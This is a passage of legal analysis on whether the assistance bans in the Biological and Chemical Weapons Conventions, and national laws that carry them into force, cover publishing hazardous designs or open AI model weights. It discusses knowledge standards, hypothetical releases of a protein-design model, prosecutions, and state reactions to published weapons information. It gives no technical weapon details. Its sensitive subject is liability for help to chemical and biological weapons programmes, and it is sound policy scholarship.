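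The landmine treaty has the same clause but adds little guidance on what the helper must know. Zimbabwe said in 2002 that assistance meant "knowingly and intentionally participating directly" or giving help with the use, transfer or production of mines. Zwijsen and colleagues report that Aust concluded from such statements in 2011 that governments tend to favour an intent requirement. The ICRC thinks practice under the other weapons treaties gives little guidance on the mental element. All of these statements apply to the BWC and the CWC only by analogy.

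The ICRC concludes that a state breaches the clause if it acts with the purpose of helping, or if it knows that its conduct would help "in the ordinary course of events". It applies this to help for armed groups and individuals as well as states. As an example of a strong case, it describes a state that supplies enriched uranium to a recipient with an active nuclear weapons programme. Anyone could infer from those facts that the supplier knew it was helping the programme, although the supplier could still try to prove that circumstances kept it from knowing.

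The phrase "ordinary course of events" also appears in the statute of the International Criminal Court, where it means something very close to certainty. The ICRC seems to require less, because under its test the state need only be reasonably sure that its help was "capable of contributing significantly" to a prohibited activity. Help can be capable of contributing without being likely to, just as a kitchen knife can kill someone but a shopkeeper who sells one does not know that it will. In the uranium example, however, the supplier knows what uranium can do and also has reliable signs of what the recipient intends. This suggests that the ICRC did not mean capability to be enough by itself, although its wording leaves room to argue that it is.

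### Publishing to unknown users

Nearly all of the debate over what a helper must know assumes a known recipient, such as an allied army or a weapons buyer. Someone who publishes a design or a model may know only that some stranger could misuse it. If such general knowledge were enough to violate the bans, they would matter far more for open science and open models.

The wording of the CWC gives some support to doing so. It forbids helping "anyone" and does not say that the helper must know the person's name. Criminal courts do not require the helper to know every detail either. In its 2006 judgment in Naser Orić's case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an accomplice need not foresee "the place, time and number of the precise crimes". Milanovic takes this to mean that knowing the general type of offence is enough. A publisher who expects somebody to use a file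 to make a nerve agent knows the type of offence.

A large audience can also turn a small risk into near certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who downloads a model has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use it for a weapon. If ten million people download it, the expected number of attempts is ten. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody tries is about one in 22,000. The publisher could then be practically certain of an attempt without having reason to suspect any particular user.

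A rule that required a known recipient would also have an awkward result. A ministry would breach the ban if it emailed a pathogen design to one laboratory that it knew made weapons. But it might not breach the ban if it knew of no such laboratory and published the same design where all of them could find it, even though it would have helped more of them.

The arguments on the other side are better. Article 16 refers to the circumstances of *the* wrongful act, and a publisher who suspects that some wrongful act will occur somewhere does not know its circumstances. The Orić judgment requires an accomplice to know less about the details of a crime, but people who do not know when a crime will happen usually still know whom they are helping. The Bosnian Genocide judgment is an even stronger argument. Serbia knew exactly which army it was supplying and that there was a serious risk of genocide,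 but the court held that this was not enough for complicity. A publisher normally knows less about any of its readers than Serbia knew about that army.

The argument from large numbers would also count against teaching chemistry. A country with big universities can be practically certain that one of its many thousands of chemistry graduates will eventually poison someone, yet nobody thinks it should stop teaching the subject. One answer is that an ordinary chemistry course does not contribute significantly to a weapon. But that answer also weakens the case against the publisher, who would have to be practically certain both that someone will try and that the file will make a significant difference. If the model in the example would make such a difference to only one in a thousand of those who try, the chance that it significantly helps even one of the ten expected attempts is about 1 percent.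 That risk may be unacceptable for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but a publisher who takes it does not know that the file will significantly help anyone.

Treating general knowledge as enough would also fit badly with the promises to exchange science for peaceful purposes. Almost any detailed paper about a dangerous pathogen could help someone with bad intentions, and its authors and their government know this. States that undertook to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of biological information are unlikely to have agreed that this knowledge alone would put them in breach.

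General knowledge is therefore probably not enough for a file with many peaceful uses. That changes if hardly anyone would want the file except to make a weapon. A government that posted complete, tested plans for a device to spread nerve agent could not plausibly claim to have expected ordinary readers. Some readers would only be curious, but the plans' only practical use would be the prohibited one, and the government would know that when it posted them. A file's content can therefore substitute for information about who will use it.

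An accuser might also argue that publishing to anonymous users is wilful blindness, because it keeps the publisher from learning who they are. This argument would rarely succeed, since most laboratories publish openly for scientific reasons and have no evidence to avoid. It would be more convincing against a state laboratory that had required users to register, noticed several applicants with links to a weapons programme, and then dropped the requirement.

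### One model with three kinds of evidence

Suppose a government laboratory, whose acts count as the state's, wants to publish the weights of a protein-design model it has trained. The model has many medical uses but could also significantly help a weapons programme.

In the first version, the laboratory posts the weights without testing whether the model can help with weapons. Its staff know, as any biologist does, that protein design tools might be misused. They do not have the purpose of helping a weapons programme, and they are not certain that they will. They are not wilfully blind either, unless they had credible evidence of a danger and skipped the test to avoid confirming it. An internal memo that advised against testing because the results "would have to be disclosed" would be strong evidence of wilful blindness. Only a standard based on risk, or on what the state should have known,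 would clearly cover the release, and the second would do so only if a careful laboratory would have run the test.

This creates a bad incentive, because a state that avoids testing is in some ways safer legally than one that tests. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly removes the incentive, since it does not cover a laboratory that had no particular reason to worry. A standard based on what the state should have known would remove more of it, which is a good policy argument for such a standard. But governments declined to put one into Article 16, and the negotiators of the nuclear ban treaty spoke of what states do "knowingly".

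In the second version, the laboratory tests the model and finds that it can solve a difficult step in designing a toxin weapon. It now knows that the model would significantly help anyone trying to make such a weapon, but still does not know that anyone is trying. Milanovic discusses a similar case, in which one state gives another information about a prisoner. The first state is certain that the information would be useful for torture, but thinks it only possible that the second will torture the prisoner. He considers this knowledge insufficient under Article 16, although it might be enough under a rule that deals specifically with risk.

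The ICRC's reference to help that is "capable of contributing significantly" could lead to a different answer, because the test establishes that the model has this capability. The ICRC also says that the more foreseeable the connection, the harder it is for a state to deny that it knew. On the better reading, which also requires some sign of what the recipients intend, the test alone does not put the state in breach. But it does remove one of the state's main defences, and any later evidence about users will count for more. A state that posted the model anyway could rely only on not knowing who would use it.

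The state could not avoid this by keeping the results from the minister who approved the release. Moynihan argues that a state has the relevant knowledge if any person whose acts count as the state's has it. Milanovic agrees that rank does not matter, but focuses on the people who decide on the help or carry it out, and acknowledges that a state's knowledge is hard to assess when its agencies do not share information. The testers in this example work for the laboratory that posts the model, so the state would struggle to deny knowing what they found. It would have a better argument if the only evidence were in the files of an intelligence service that had never heard of the model.

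In the third version, an allied government warns the laboratory that a named military programme is using the model to design a toxin weapon, and supplies convincing evidence. If the warning arrives before the laboratory posts a new version, the state now knows the user and the purpose, which it did not before. Posting the new version would probably breach the CWC if it gave the programme significant further help. The laboratory's wish to serve medical researchers would be no defence under a knowledge standard, though it might be under a strict purpose standard. A vague or disputed warning would not have the same effect, but the laboratory could not simply refuse to read the evidence.

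A warning that arrives after the release does not make the original posting unlawful. Moynihan explains that a state's responsibility can change as it learns more, and that it can stop helping without admitting that its earlier help was wrongful. Once warned, the state has to consider everything it is still doing for the programme. Correcting errors in the model, publishing an improved version or answering the programme's technical questions would be new help given with full knowledge.

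Leaving the old file online is a less certain breach, because the programme already has a copy and may gain nothing more from continued access. A warning about chemical shipments often comes in time to cancel the next delivery, but a single download of open weights can complete the help. The state may therefore learn enough to be responsible only when it has little left to withhold.

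## National laws that carry the ban to companies and researchers

The BWC and the CWC bind only states, so national criminal statutes and export rules apply the assistance ban to private developers and researchers. These laws differ from country to country. For example, carelessly helping a foreign weapons programme is a crime under German law, but the equivalent American offences require knowledge.

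### What the treaties require governments to enact

Article VII of the CWC requires each State Party to extend the treaty's bans to people and companies and to back them with criminal penalties. Assistance is one of the banned activities, so each State Party must make it a crime, including when its own citizens commit it abroad. In its bill to carry out the treaty, *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1994), the German government cited Article VII as a reason for creating criminal offences.

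Article IV of the BWC requires less, since it does not mention criminal law or helping others. The 2006 declaration, as reprinted by the BWC Seventh Review Conference, called for "penal legislation" and asked governments to apply it to their nationals abroad where their constitutions allow. It did not add assistance to the activities Article IV covers.

A government could therefore punish growing a pathogen for a weapon without having a specific offence of teaching someone else to do it. General rules on accomplices cover some of this teaching, but often only if another person commits or attempts a crime under the same country's law. Security Council Resolution 1540 addresses assistance more directly by requiring national laws that also cover assisting or financing private weapons work.

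### How five countries define the offence

| Provision | Conduct covered | Whom the accused helps | Mental element | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 18 USC 175 (biological) | Assisting development, production, transfer, possession and similar acts | A foreign state or any organisation | Knowledge | Offences by or against US nationals |
| United States, 18 USC 229 (chemical) | Assisting or inducing "in any way" | Any person | Knowledge | Offences by or against US nationals, or against federal property |
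| United Kingdom, 2001 Act, section 50 | Aiding, abetting, counselling, procuring or inciting weapons work overseas | Anyone who is not a UK person | None stated; the general law requires intent to help | UK nationals and companies anywhere |
| Germany, War Weapons Control Act, sections 18 to 21 | Inducing or promoting development, manufacture, trade and similar acts | Anyone | Intent, with a lower sentence for gross carelessness | Germans anywhere, whatever the local law |
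| India, 2000 Act, section 13 | Assisting, encouraging or inducing any activity the CWC forbids to a State Party | Any person | None stated | Indian citizens, and foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies |
| Kiribati, 2006 Act, section 5 | The same as India | Any person | Intent or recklessness | Citizens, residents who are citizens of other countries, and anyone later present in Kiribati |

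The American biological weapons offence is wider than the BWC's assistance ban in two ways. According to GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it covers anyone who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization", which includes a terrorist group. It also covers help with development, which the BWC's ban does not mention. The assistance clause does not cover help to a lone individual, but the general federal law on aiding and abetting can. Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* reads the section as also punishing attempts to assist. Congress added a note in 1990 that it did not intend the law to restrict peaceful research.

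The chemical weapons offence covers help to "any person" but, unlike the CWC, leaves out "encourage". Merely praising chemical weapons is therefore not an offence under it, but knowingly supplying a design for one may be. The text on GovInfo also allows the government to seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. The government needs to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, so a company could have to pay without a criminal conviction.

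That offence is helping someone "to violate" the American ban. A defendant might argue that a foreigner who makes nerve agent in another country does not violate an American statute, so nobody can be guilty of helping. British law avoids this argument because section 50 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* applies if the foreigner's act would have been an offence had a UK person done it. A British chemist who helps a weapons laboratory overseas can therefore get a life sentence even though British law does not bind the laboratory. The Act's explanatory notes describe the offence as one that UK persons commit outside the country, but the section's wording also covers anyone who gives the help from inside the UK.

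Section 50 does not state a mental element. Its verbs come from the general law on accomplices, and in *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and know the existing facts that make it criminal. Foreseeing the crime is only evidence of intent. Parliament set a lower standard for handing over a biological agent, which requires only "reason to believe" that someone is likely to keep or use it for non-peaceful purposes. It is therefore easier to convict a researcher for mailing a culture to a suspicious buyer than for publishing instructions for growing it.

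Germany's law goes furthest among the larger countries. Inducing or promoting work on a biological or chemical weapon normally carries at least two years in prison. Intent in German law includes recognising that a result is possible and accepting it, so a supplier can have intent without being sure of the buyer's plans. Section 20 also sets a penalty of up to three years in prison, or a fine, for inducing or promoting such work *leichtfertig*. The term is usually translated as "recklessly", but it is closer to gross negligence and can apply to a person who didn't notice the risk. A software seller who never opened a buyer's letter describing a weapons project might meet this standard.

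The wording was already in a bill before the German parliament in 1990 (Deutscher Bundestag, 1990). Parliament debated the ban alongside motions about German companies' possible part in producing chemical weapons in Libya, which helps to explain why the ban covers careless suppliers.

Germany's *Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz* (1961) protects ordinary science in two ways. Its weapons list excludes substances, organisms and equipment that serve civil purposes or scientific, medical or industrial research, and the act exempts work that is suited to and intended for protection against these weapons. As worded, the offence of promotion requires that the accused promoted some actual weapons work, so carelessly publishing a paper would not be enough if nobody used it for a weapon. Section 21 (text on lexmea) applies these rules to Germans wherever they act. Switzerland's *Kriegsmaterialgesetz* (text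 on LexFind) contains a similar ban on inducing and promoting weapons work.

India copied the treaty's language almost unchanged. Section 13 of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* forbids any person to "assist, encourage or induce, in any manner, any person" to do what the CWC forbids to a State Party. The section does not mention knowledge or intent, so an Indian judge, like an interpreter of the treaty, must decide whether either is required. Indian courts generally presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind, so they would probably not convict someone who helped unwittingly. The act also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Indian companies, so an Indian developer could not avoid it by releasing a model through one.

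Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* specifies the required mental state, which India left open. It copies the treaty's words and adds "intentionally or recklessly". In countries with English legal traditions, a person is usually reckless if they see a risk and unreasonably take it. A developer who released a model after their own tests had found that it could help with a nerve agent would face greater legal risk under this wording than under any American statute. The act also attributes an employee's knowledge to the company if the employee was acting within the scope of the job, so a company could not defend itself by showing that the test results never reached its directors. Kiribati is unlikely to prosecute a foreign AI company, but a larger state could adopt the same standard without breaching the CWC.

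### The American ban on teaching people to make weapons

All these offences are easiest to apply to someone who supplies a known customer. The US Congress dealt with publication separately, in section 842(p) of the federal criminal code. The section covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, which includes chemical and biological weapons. It also covers distributing such information "by any means". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), that clearly includes the internet, and companies as well as individuals can commit the offence. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, with fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation.

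The information need only relate "in whole or in part" to making or using the weapon, so a paper, a laboratory protocol or a design file could easily qualify. A prosecutor might even argue that a model trained on such material does. The mental element is much narrower. The text in PolicyRisk's *§842 Unlawful Acts*, a copy from April 2026, has two branches:

- Intent: the distributor intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence, or to further one. The distributor needs no particular recipient in mind, so this branch can cover a file posted for the whole world.
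- Knowledge: the distributor gives the information to a person "knowing that such person intends to use" it for such a crime. The distributor need not want the crime to happen, but must know of a particular person's plan.

Neither branch covers a publisher who wishes nobody harm but expects some unknown reader to misuse the file. A biologist who posts a complete method for producing a toxin may be irresponsible, but knowing that the method is dangerous is not enough to make him guilty of this offence. He would be guilty if a reader then told him of a plan to poison a crowd, asked for help with one step, and he gave it.

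Congress had considered a broader offence. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. In June the Senate approved an amendment by Senator Dianne Feinstein that would have punished anyone who distributed bomb-making information intending or knowing that it "will be used" for a crime. Because this wording did not require the distributor to know who would use the information, a prosecutor could have tried to charge a publisher who was practically certain that at least one of many readers would build a bomb.

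Negotiators from the two houses removed the amendment and asked the Attorney General for a study instead. The Justice Department reported in April 1997 that anyone could easily find detailed weapons instructions in reference books, underground publications and online. Circumstantial evidence suggested that defendants in a number of crimes had relied on such material, and law enforcement agencies expected it to play a significant role in future attacks. The department nevertheless recommended punishing only people who intended the instructions to be used in a crime or knew that "a particular recipient" planned one. Congress followed this advice in 1999, attaching the provision to a bill for the relief of the company Kerr-McGee.

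American legislators had good reason to think that open publication would contribute to some attacks, but they chose not to punish people merely for publishing with that knowledge. Their choice is weak evidence of what the CWC or the BWC means, because it rested largely on the US constitution. But it is a rare case of a legislature dealing with the same problem that arises when a state posts a file for unknown users.

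The Supreme Court has probably narrowed the offence in section 842(p) since the Congressional Research Service described it in 2003. At that time, a "crime of violence" was either an offence with force as one of its elements or a felony that by its nature carried a substantial risk of force. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down the second part of that definition as too vague. Developing or possessing a biological weapon does not require force, so the section may no longer cover information meant only to help someone make one, though it still covers information meant for an attack.

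### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US constitution limits all of these offences when the help consists of words. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Instructions on a website seldom meet that test, because a reader may act on them years later or never. In a 2002 case about computer-generated pornography, the Court added that the government may not ban speech on the ground that it makes a crime more likely "at some indefinite future time". The usual argument against publishing a hazardous design depends on the same kind of risk.

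Teaching a technique for a particular crime gets much less First Amendment protection. Federal appeals courts have rejected *Brandenburg* defences from a man who taught a group to make bombs for an expected civil disorder, a supplier of instructions for making illegal drugs, and a tax adviser who followed up his fraudulent seminars with personal help. The Justice Department reasoned in 1997 that such teaching differs little from aiding and abetting. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Congress could apparently ban instruction in violence only where the instructor intends people to act on it or knows, with some specificity, that they will.

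A publisher may be liable for what strangers do with its instructions. In 1993 a hired killer who had used *Hit Man*, a mail-order murder manual, killed three people in Maryland. Their relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Press, and in 1997 a federal appeals court allowed the case to go to trial. Paladin had conceded, for that stage of the case only, that it intended criminals to use the book. Few publishers would concede this, and without such a concession it is hard to prove what they intended unknown readers to do. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided the case.

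In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign groups that the government had designated as terrorist, even when the advice was about peaceful methods. The Court did so partly because the ban covered only work done for a group or in coordination with it, and left people free to speak independently. Teaching protein design to a designated group could therefore be a crime even if posting the same lesson publicly, with no connection to the group, would not be.

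### Support under US export rules

Americans may need a licence to use published files for a weapons programme even when the export exemption for those files applies. Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations requires a "US person" to get a licence before supporting chemical or biological weapons work anywhere in the world. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the weapons work.

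A person can provide support without transferring a controlled item. For example, if an American engineer adapts an open-weight protein model that anyone can download for a foreign laboratory that is developing a toxin weapon, the work counts as support even though the export rules don't cover the model.

The regulations define knowledge more broadly than most criminal laws. Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, and officials may infer it from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. The support rule also requires a person to know only that the service *may* help. Together, the two provisions come close to a risk standard. The Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty without proving that the violation was wilful, but a criminal conviction requires wilfulness and carries a maximum sentence of 20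 years.

A developer with millions of users might be aware of a high probability that at least one of them will try to make a weapon. The argument that this awareness counts as knowledge is stronger under the support rule than under section 842(p), which requires knowledge of a particular person's plan. But posting a free file for nobody in particular is not a contract or employment, and is a service only in a loose sense. If every public upload counted as a service, the support rule would also largely undo the exemption for publication. The rule applies much more naturally to consulting, custom training or technical help for a known client.

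The Commerce Department applied these rules to AI in a policy statement on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would rescind its controls on unpublished model weights. The statement covered training models for organisations headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The department warned that companies might need a licence to supply advanced chips for such training, or to let a customer switch existing chips to that use, if they knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A US person who helped with the training might also need a licence, even without supplying hardware.

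An American contractor who fixes a failing training run for a Chinese institute, knowing that the model is for designing chemical weapons, is a clear example. A company that trains a general model for its own purposes and posts the weights is not a clear example, even if someone at the same institute downloads them. The guidance explains how the department reads the existing rules. It is not a regulation and created no new offence, and the rules would still apply if the department withdrew it.

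### Prosecutions for publishing

Nobody appears to have been prosecuted under the weapons offences in the table only for publishing a chemical or biological design. The nearest American case concerned explosives. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website in California, hosted a guide that included bomb-making instructions. In 2003 he pleaded guilty under the intent branch of section 842(p) and received a year in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, no appeal court considered whether the charge was compatible with free speech.

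Later cases have usually involved more contact with the recipient. Jarrett Smith, an American soldier, pleaded guilty under section 842(p) in 2020 after giving instructions for explosives to people online, including an undercover agent who spoke of an attack. Waheba Dais of Wisconsin kept an online library of instructions for explosives and poisons, and suggested the toxin ricin to an undercover agent. She pleaded guilty in 2019 to attempting to support Islamic State, so the case did not depend on the library alone.

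Sharing public knowledge with a particular government can also be a crime under sanctions law. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, gave a talk on cryptocurrency in North Korea in 2019 and was later sentenced to more than five years in prison for conspiring to violate US sanctions. His lawyers argued that the talk contained only general, publicly available information. But the charge depended on his providing a service to North Korea, and he would have been in a much stronger legal position if he had posted the talk online from home.

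British terrorism law comes closer to punishing publication itself. Under section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who disseminates a terrorist publication can be guilty even if they were only reckless about whether it would help terrorists. In 2011 an English court convicted Terence Brown, who had sold discs of bomb and poison recipes over the internet for profit, of this and other offences, and the Court of Appeal upheld his convictions. Instructions fall under the section only if some readers are likely to think they were included wholly or mainly to help terrorists. A manual for spreading nerve agent in a station might meet that test, but a protein-design model with thousands of medical users almost certainly would not.

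## How states have reacted to published weapons designs

Governments seldom explain how they interpret the bans on helping others get weapons, so their reactions to published designs are useful evidence of their views. Weapons information has appeared in patents, a memoir and a magazine article, and on a government website. Some governments objected strongly but relied on other treaty articles or on secrecy laws. None appears to have invoked the assistance ban in either the BWC or the CWC.

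### The mosquito drone patent

In March 2015 the US Patent and Trademark Office granted patent 8,967,029, for an unmanned aircraft that carries infected mosquitoes to a chosen area and releases them. The inventor described sickness as a valuable military tool and wrote about agents that could "wipe out 100 percent of the enemy troops". The office publishes the patents it grants, so anyone can read the description.

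Russia took the matter up seven years later, after invading Ukraine in February 2022. It accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories and requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the BWC. The only previous such meeting was in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest.

Russia complained about the patent in *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022), a working paper for the meeting. It reasoned that American law allows a patent only if the applicant fully describes an actual machine, so someone had already developed the mosquito container and could manufacture it at any time. Russia cited the patent and the work in Ukraine as evidence that the United States had violated Article I, which forbids developing biological weapons. It also argued that the invention fell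 under Article IV, which requires governments to stop private people from doing what Article I forbids.

The first argument rests on a mistake about patent law. An American applicant must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, but does not have to build it first. The argument under Article IV is better. A device for dropping infected insects on soldiers is a means of delivery designed for hostile use, which Article I covers. Drawing up a detailed design for one could count as developing it, and if so, the United States should have stopped the inventor. But a description that nobody could turn into a working weapon would hardly count as development.

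Russia asked about three American patents related to turning toxins into weapons, according to *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022). The United States replied that issuing a patent breaches neither the BWC nor the CWC. A patent doesn't give its owner the right to produce the invention, only a legal means of stopping others from using it. The United States added that several parties to the two treaties, including Russia, had issued similar patents, and that it might therefore be useful to discuss "best practices for identifying and addressing such applications".

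The US delegation also said that making biological weapons is a crime in the United States and that granting a patent does not mean the government condones the inventor's claims. Igor Kirillov, the general commanding Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical protection troops, called this an evasion. He repeated the claim that a US patent requires an existing device, according to TASS's *US dodges issue of patents on drones delivering biological weapons*. Russia had already complained about American patents in April 2018, when its foreign ministry counted about 140 related to nerve agents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2018).

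The American reply is a good answer to the charge that the government had authorised a weapon. If anything, the patent allowed its owner to stop others from building the drone. But the reply does not address publication, which is what would matter under the assistance ban. The patent office is a state organ, so its publications are acts of the United States, and their purpose is to teach readers how to make things. The risk of infringing an American patent is unlikely to deter a foreign weapons programme.

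Even so, an Article III complaint about the mosquito drone would probably have failed. The general idea of releasing insects from an aircraft contributes little to a weapon, and there is no sign that the patent examiners knew of anyone seeking it for a weapons programme. A patent containing a tested method for making a toxin more stable would be harder to defend. American officials seem to have seen some reason to catch such applications, whatever the treaties require, since they made the suggestion about best practices. The United States already has a suitable law, which since 1951 has allowed the government to withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if publication would harm national security.

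The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that 89 States Parties attended and reached no consensus on the outcome. Lentzos sorted their responses in *Biological weapon allegations*. Russia alone alleged that the United States and Ukraine had violated the treaty, and 42 states rejected the allegations. Eight, including China and Iran, supported Russia's use of the procedure and indicated that there were questions to answer. Twelve took neither side, and 25 expressed no view publicly. Most of the argument was about laboratories, pathogen collections and American funding, so the states that rejected the allegations did not necessarily agree with the American position on patents.

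In the Security Council, only China joined Russia in voting for its proposed inquiry, while three members voted against it and ten abstained. At the review conference a few weeks later, Russia blocked any mention of these proceedings and their outcomes in the final document, as Zanders (2023) explains in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*. The conference ended without a formal review of the treaty, so the dispute deprived the parties of a chance to update their agreed reading of Article III. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) was still pressing its allegations about the laboratories two years later.

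### Whether anyone cited Article III

Russia's complaint about the patents, like its wider case, cited Articles I and IV of the BWC but not Article III. The Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022) relied on Article I alone. The "Article III" mentioned in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) is part of a 2005 agreement between the US Defense Department and Ukraine's health ministry. Kirillov named Articles I and IV as the ones violated when he summed up the meeting, in a briefing that a news site reposted as The Duran's *Briefing by the Chief of nuclear, biologic and chemical protection troops* (2022).

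Russia's failure to cite Article III is very weak evidence about whether the article covers publishing a design, because Russia also didn't cite it for conduct the article plainly forbids. Russia's main accusation was that the Pentagon had paid for and directed military biological work in another country, and it even wrote of the Pentagon's "most direct assistance" to the laboratories. Funding another state's biological weapons is a clear breach of Article III, but Russia probably preferred the graver charge that the United States was developing weapons itself.

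Another delegation may have raised the article, but the meeting was private, with no broadcast or summary records. The only records of the discussion are more than seventy working papers and any statements that states asked to have published.

### The Iraqi document website

The closest case to a state publishing a weapons design began on 16 March 2006, when the office of John Negroponte, the US Director of National Intelligence, started posting documents that American forces had captured in Iraq. Several members of Congress had pressed for their release, and one argued that questions remained about what had happened to Iraq's banned weapons. Negroponte warned that the government had not determined whether the papers were accurate or authentic.

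In April Demetrius Perricos, who headed the UN commission responsible for inspecting Iraq's weapons, told American officials that he was worried about a document describing Iraq's chemical weapons programme, according to Kerr's *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist*. The inspectors recognised it because Iraq had given them the same document under Security Council resolutions adopted after the 1991 Gulf War. The commission's spokesman later said it contained "recipes" and "cookbooks" that the inspectors thought should not be public. The Americans removed it about a week after Perricos's warning.

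The rest of the site stayed online until November, when the *New York Times* reported that other files could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Negroponte's office then suspended public access to the whole site. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency had also been concerned, but the agency had not yet warned the United States when the story ran.

Several elements of the CWC's assistance ban are easy to establish here. Negroponte's office was a state organ, so its posting of the file was an act of the United States. The ban covers helping "anyone", so it does not require a chosen recipient. If the only other copies were in UN and Iraqi archives, the United States also could not have argued that it was only repeating public information.

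It is less clear whether the file would have made a significant contribution to a weapon. In *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, Aftergood (2006) doubted that the nuclear papers mattered much, since the basics of bomb design had been public for decades. He also thought that calling such documents "cookbooks" grossly exaggerated their usefulness. But the UN inspectors, who had far more experience of Iraq's programme than any journalist, used that word for the chemical file.

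Knowledge would be the hardest element to prove. The officials posted thousands of pages for historical and political reasons, and they seem to have had no particular weapon-maker in mind. An accuser could reply that they did not need to know who would read the recipes, because working recipes for chemical weapons have hardly any other practical use. That argument became stronger in April, when Perricos told the officials what the file contained, which they may not have realised before. If they had ignored him, they would have been publishing the recipes despite a clear warning from experts. They avoided most of that legal risk by removing the file within about a week.

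Removing the file does not show that they thought the CWC required it. Perricos worked for the UN, not a State Party, and in Kerr's account the inspectors objected simply because they thought the recipes should not be public. A careful official would have taken the file down for that reason even without a treaty. The episode is good evidence that the United States considered this kind of publication a mistake, but it does little to show that the government thought it was unlawful.

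In a similar earlier case, the *New York Times* reported in January 2002 that the US government was selling declassified documents on how to produce biological weapons. Officials then withdrew many thousands of declassified documents from public access, which Aftergood thought was probably prudent. In March the White House issued guidance on safeguarding information about weapons of mass destruction. The government treated the matter as a failure of secrecy. No State Party appears to have complained that the sales breached Article III of the BWC, although the seller was a state and anyone could buy the documents.

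### The Novichok memoir

How governments react to published material can show whether they consider it dangerous and which rules they think apply, even when the publisher is a private author.

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute where the Soviet Union secretly developed a family of nerve agents called Novichok. In 1992 he helped reveal the programme in the Russian press. Russia arrested and tried him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. He moved to the United States, and in 2008 he published a memoir, *State Secrets*, which included the chemical structures of several of the agents.

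In 2009 the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book, to say that they were unfamiliar with the subject, and to report any foreign official who brought it up. The instructions became public when WikiLeaks released American diplomatic cables. At the OPCW, scientific advisers preparing for the CWC's 2013 review conference mentioned a former Soviet scientist's claims about Novichok, but said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

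In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Few people outside specialist circles had heard of these agents even then, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), and the agents were not on the CWC's lists of controlled chemicals. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility. Russian officials argued that laboratories elsewhere could have produced the poison because Mirzayanov's memoir had made the formulas public. They do not appear to have accused the United States of breaching the CWC by letting him publish it.

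In November 2019 the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The list is public, and it has to describe the chemicals so that governments and companies can recognise them. The parties therefore jointly published the same general kind of information as Mirzayanov had. This is the strongest evidence from the affair, because it shows that the parties do not always regard revealing a weapon's chemical structure as forbidden help. But it covers only a limited kind of disclosure, since a structure identifies a chemical without explaining how to make it, and the parties published these structures to control the agents.

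### The hydrogen bomb article

The BWC's assistance ban comes from a clause in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a nuclear case from 1979 offers a comparison. In February of that year, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the US Department of Energy to check the accuracy of a draft article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, about how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials answered that a significant part of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those passages. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

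In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the secret material. He wrote that he knew of no earlier American order of this kind against a publication. The magazine argued that anyone who looked for the information could already find it. The government replied that even public facts can become dangerous when an author selects and combines them. Warren found that the article contained some vital concepts that were not public, and he also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to put the rest together.

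He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation move faster and avoid dead ends. A lawyer could use much the same reasoning to argue under the BWC or the CWC that a publication makes a significant contribution to a weapons programme, even if most of its readers could never build anything.

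Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which forbids anyone to disclose secret nuclear data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The spread of nuclear weapons was central to the government's case, and the Secretary of State declared that the article would increase it. Officials may have mentioned the Non-Proliferation Treaty in their written evidence, but Warren did not mention it, and it played no part in his ruling.

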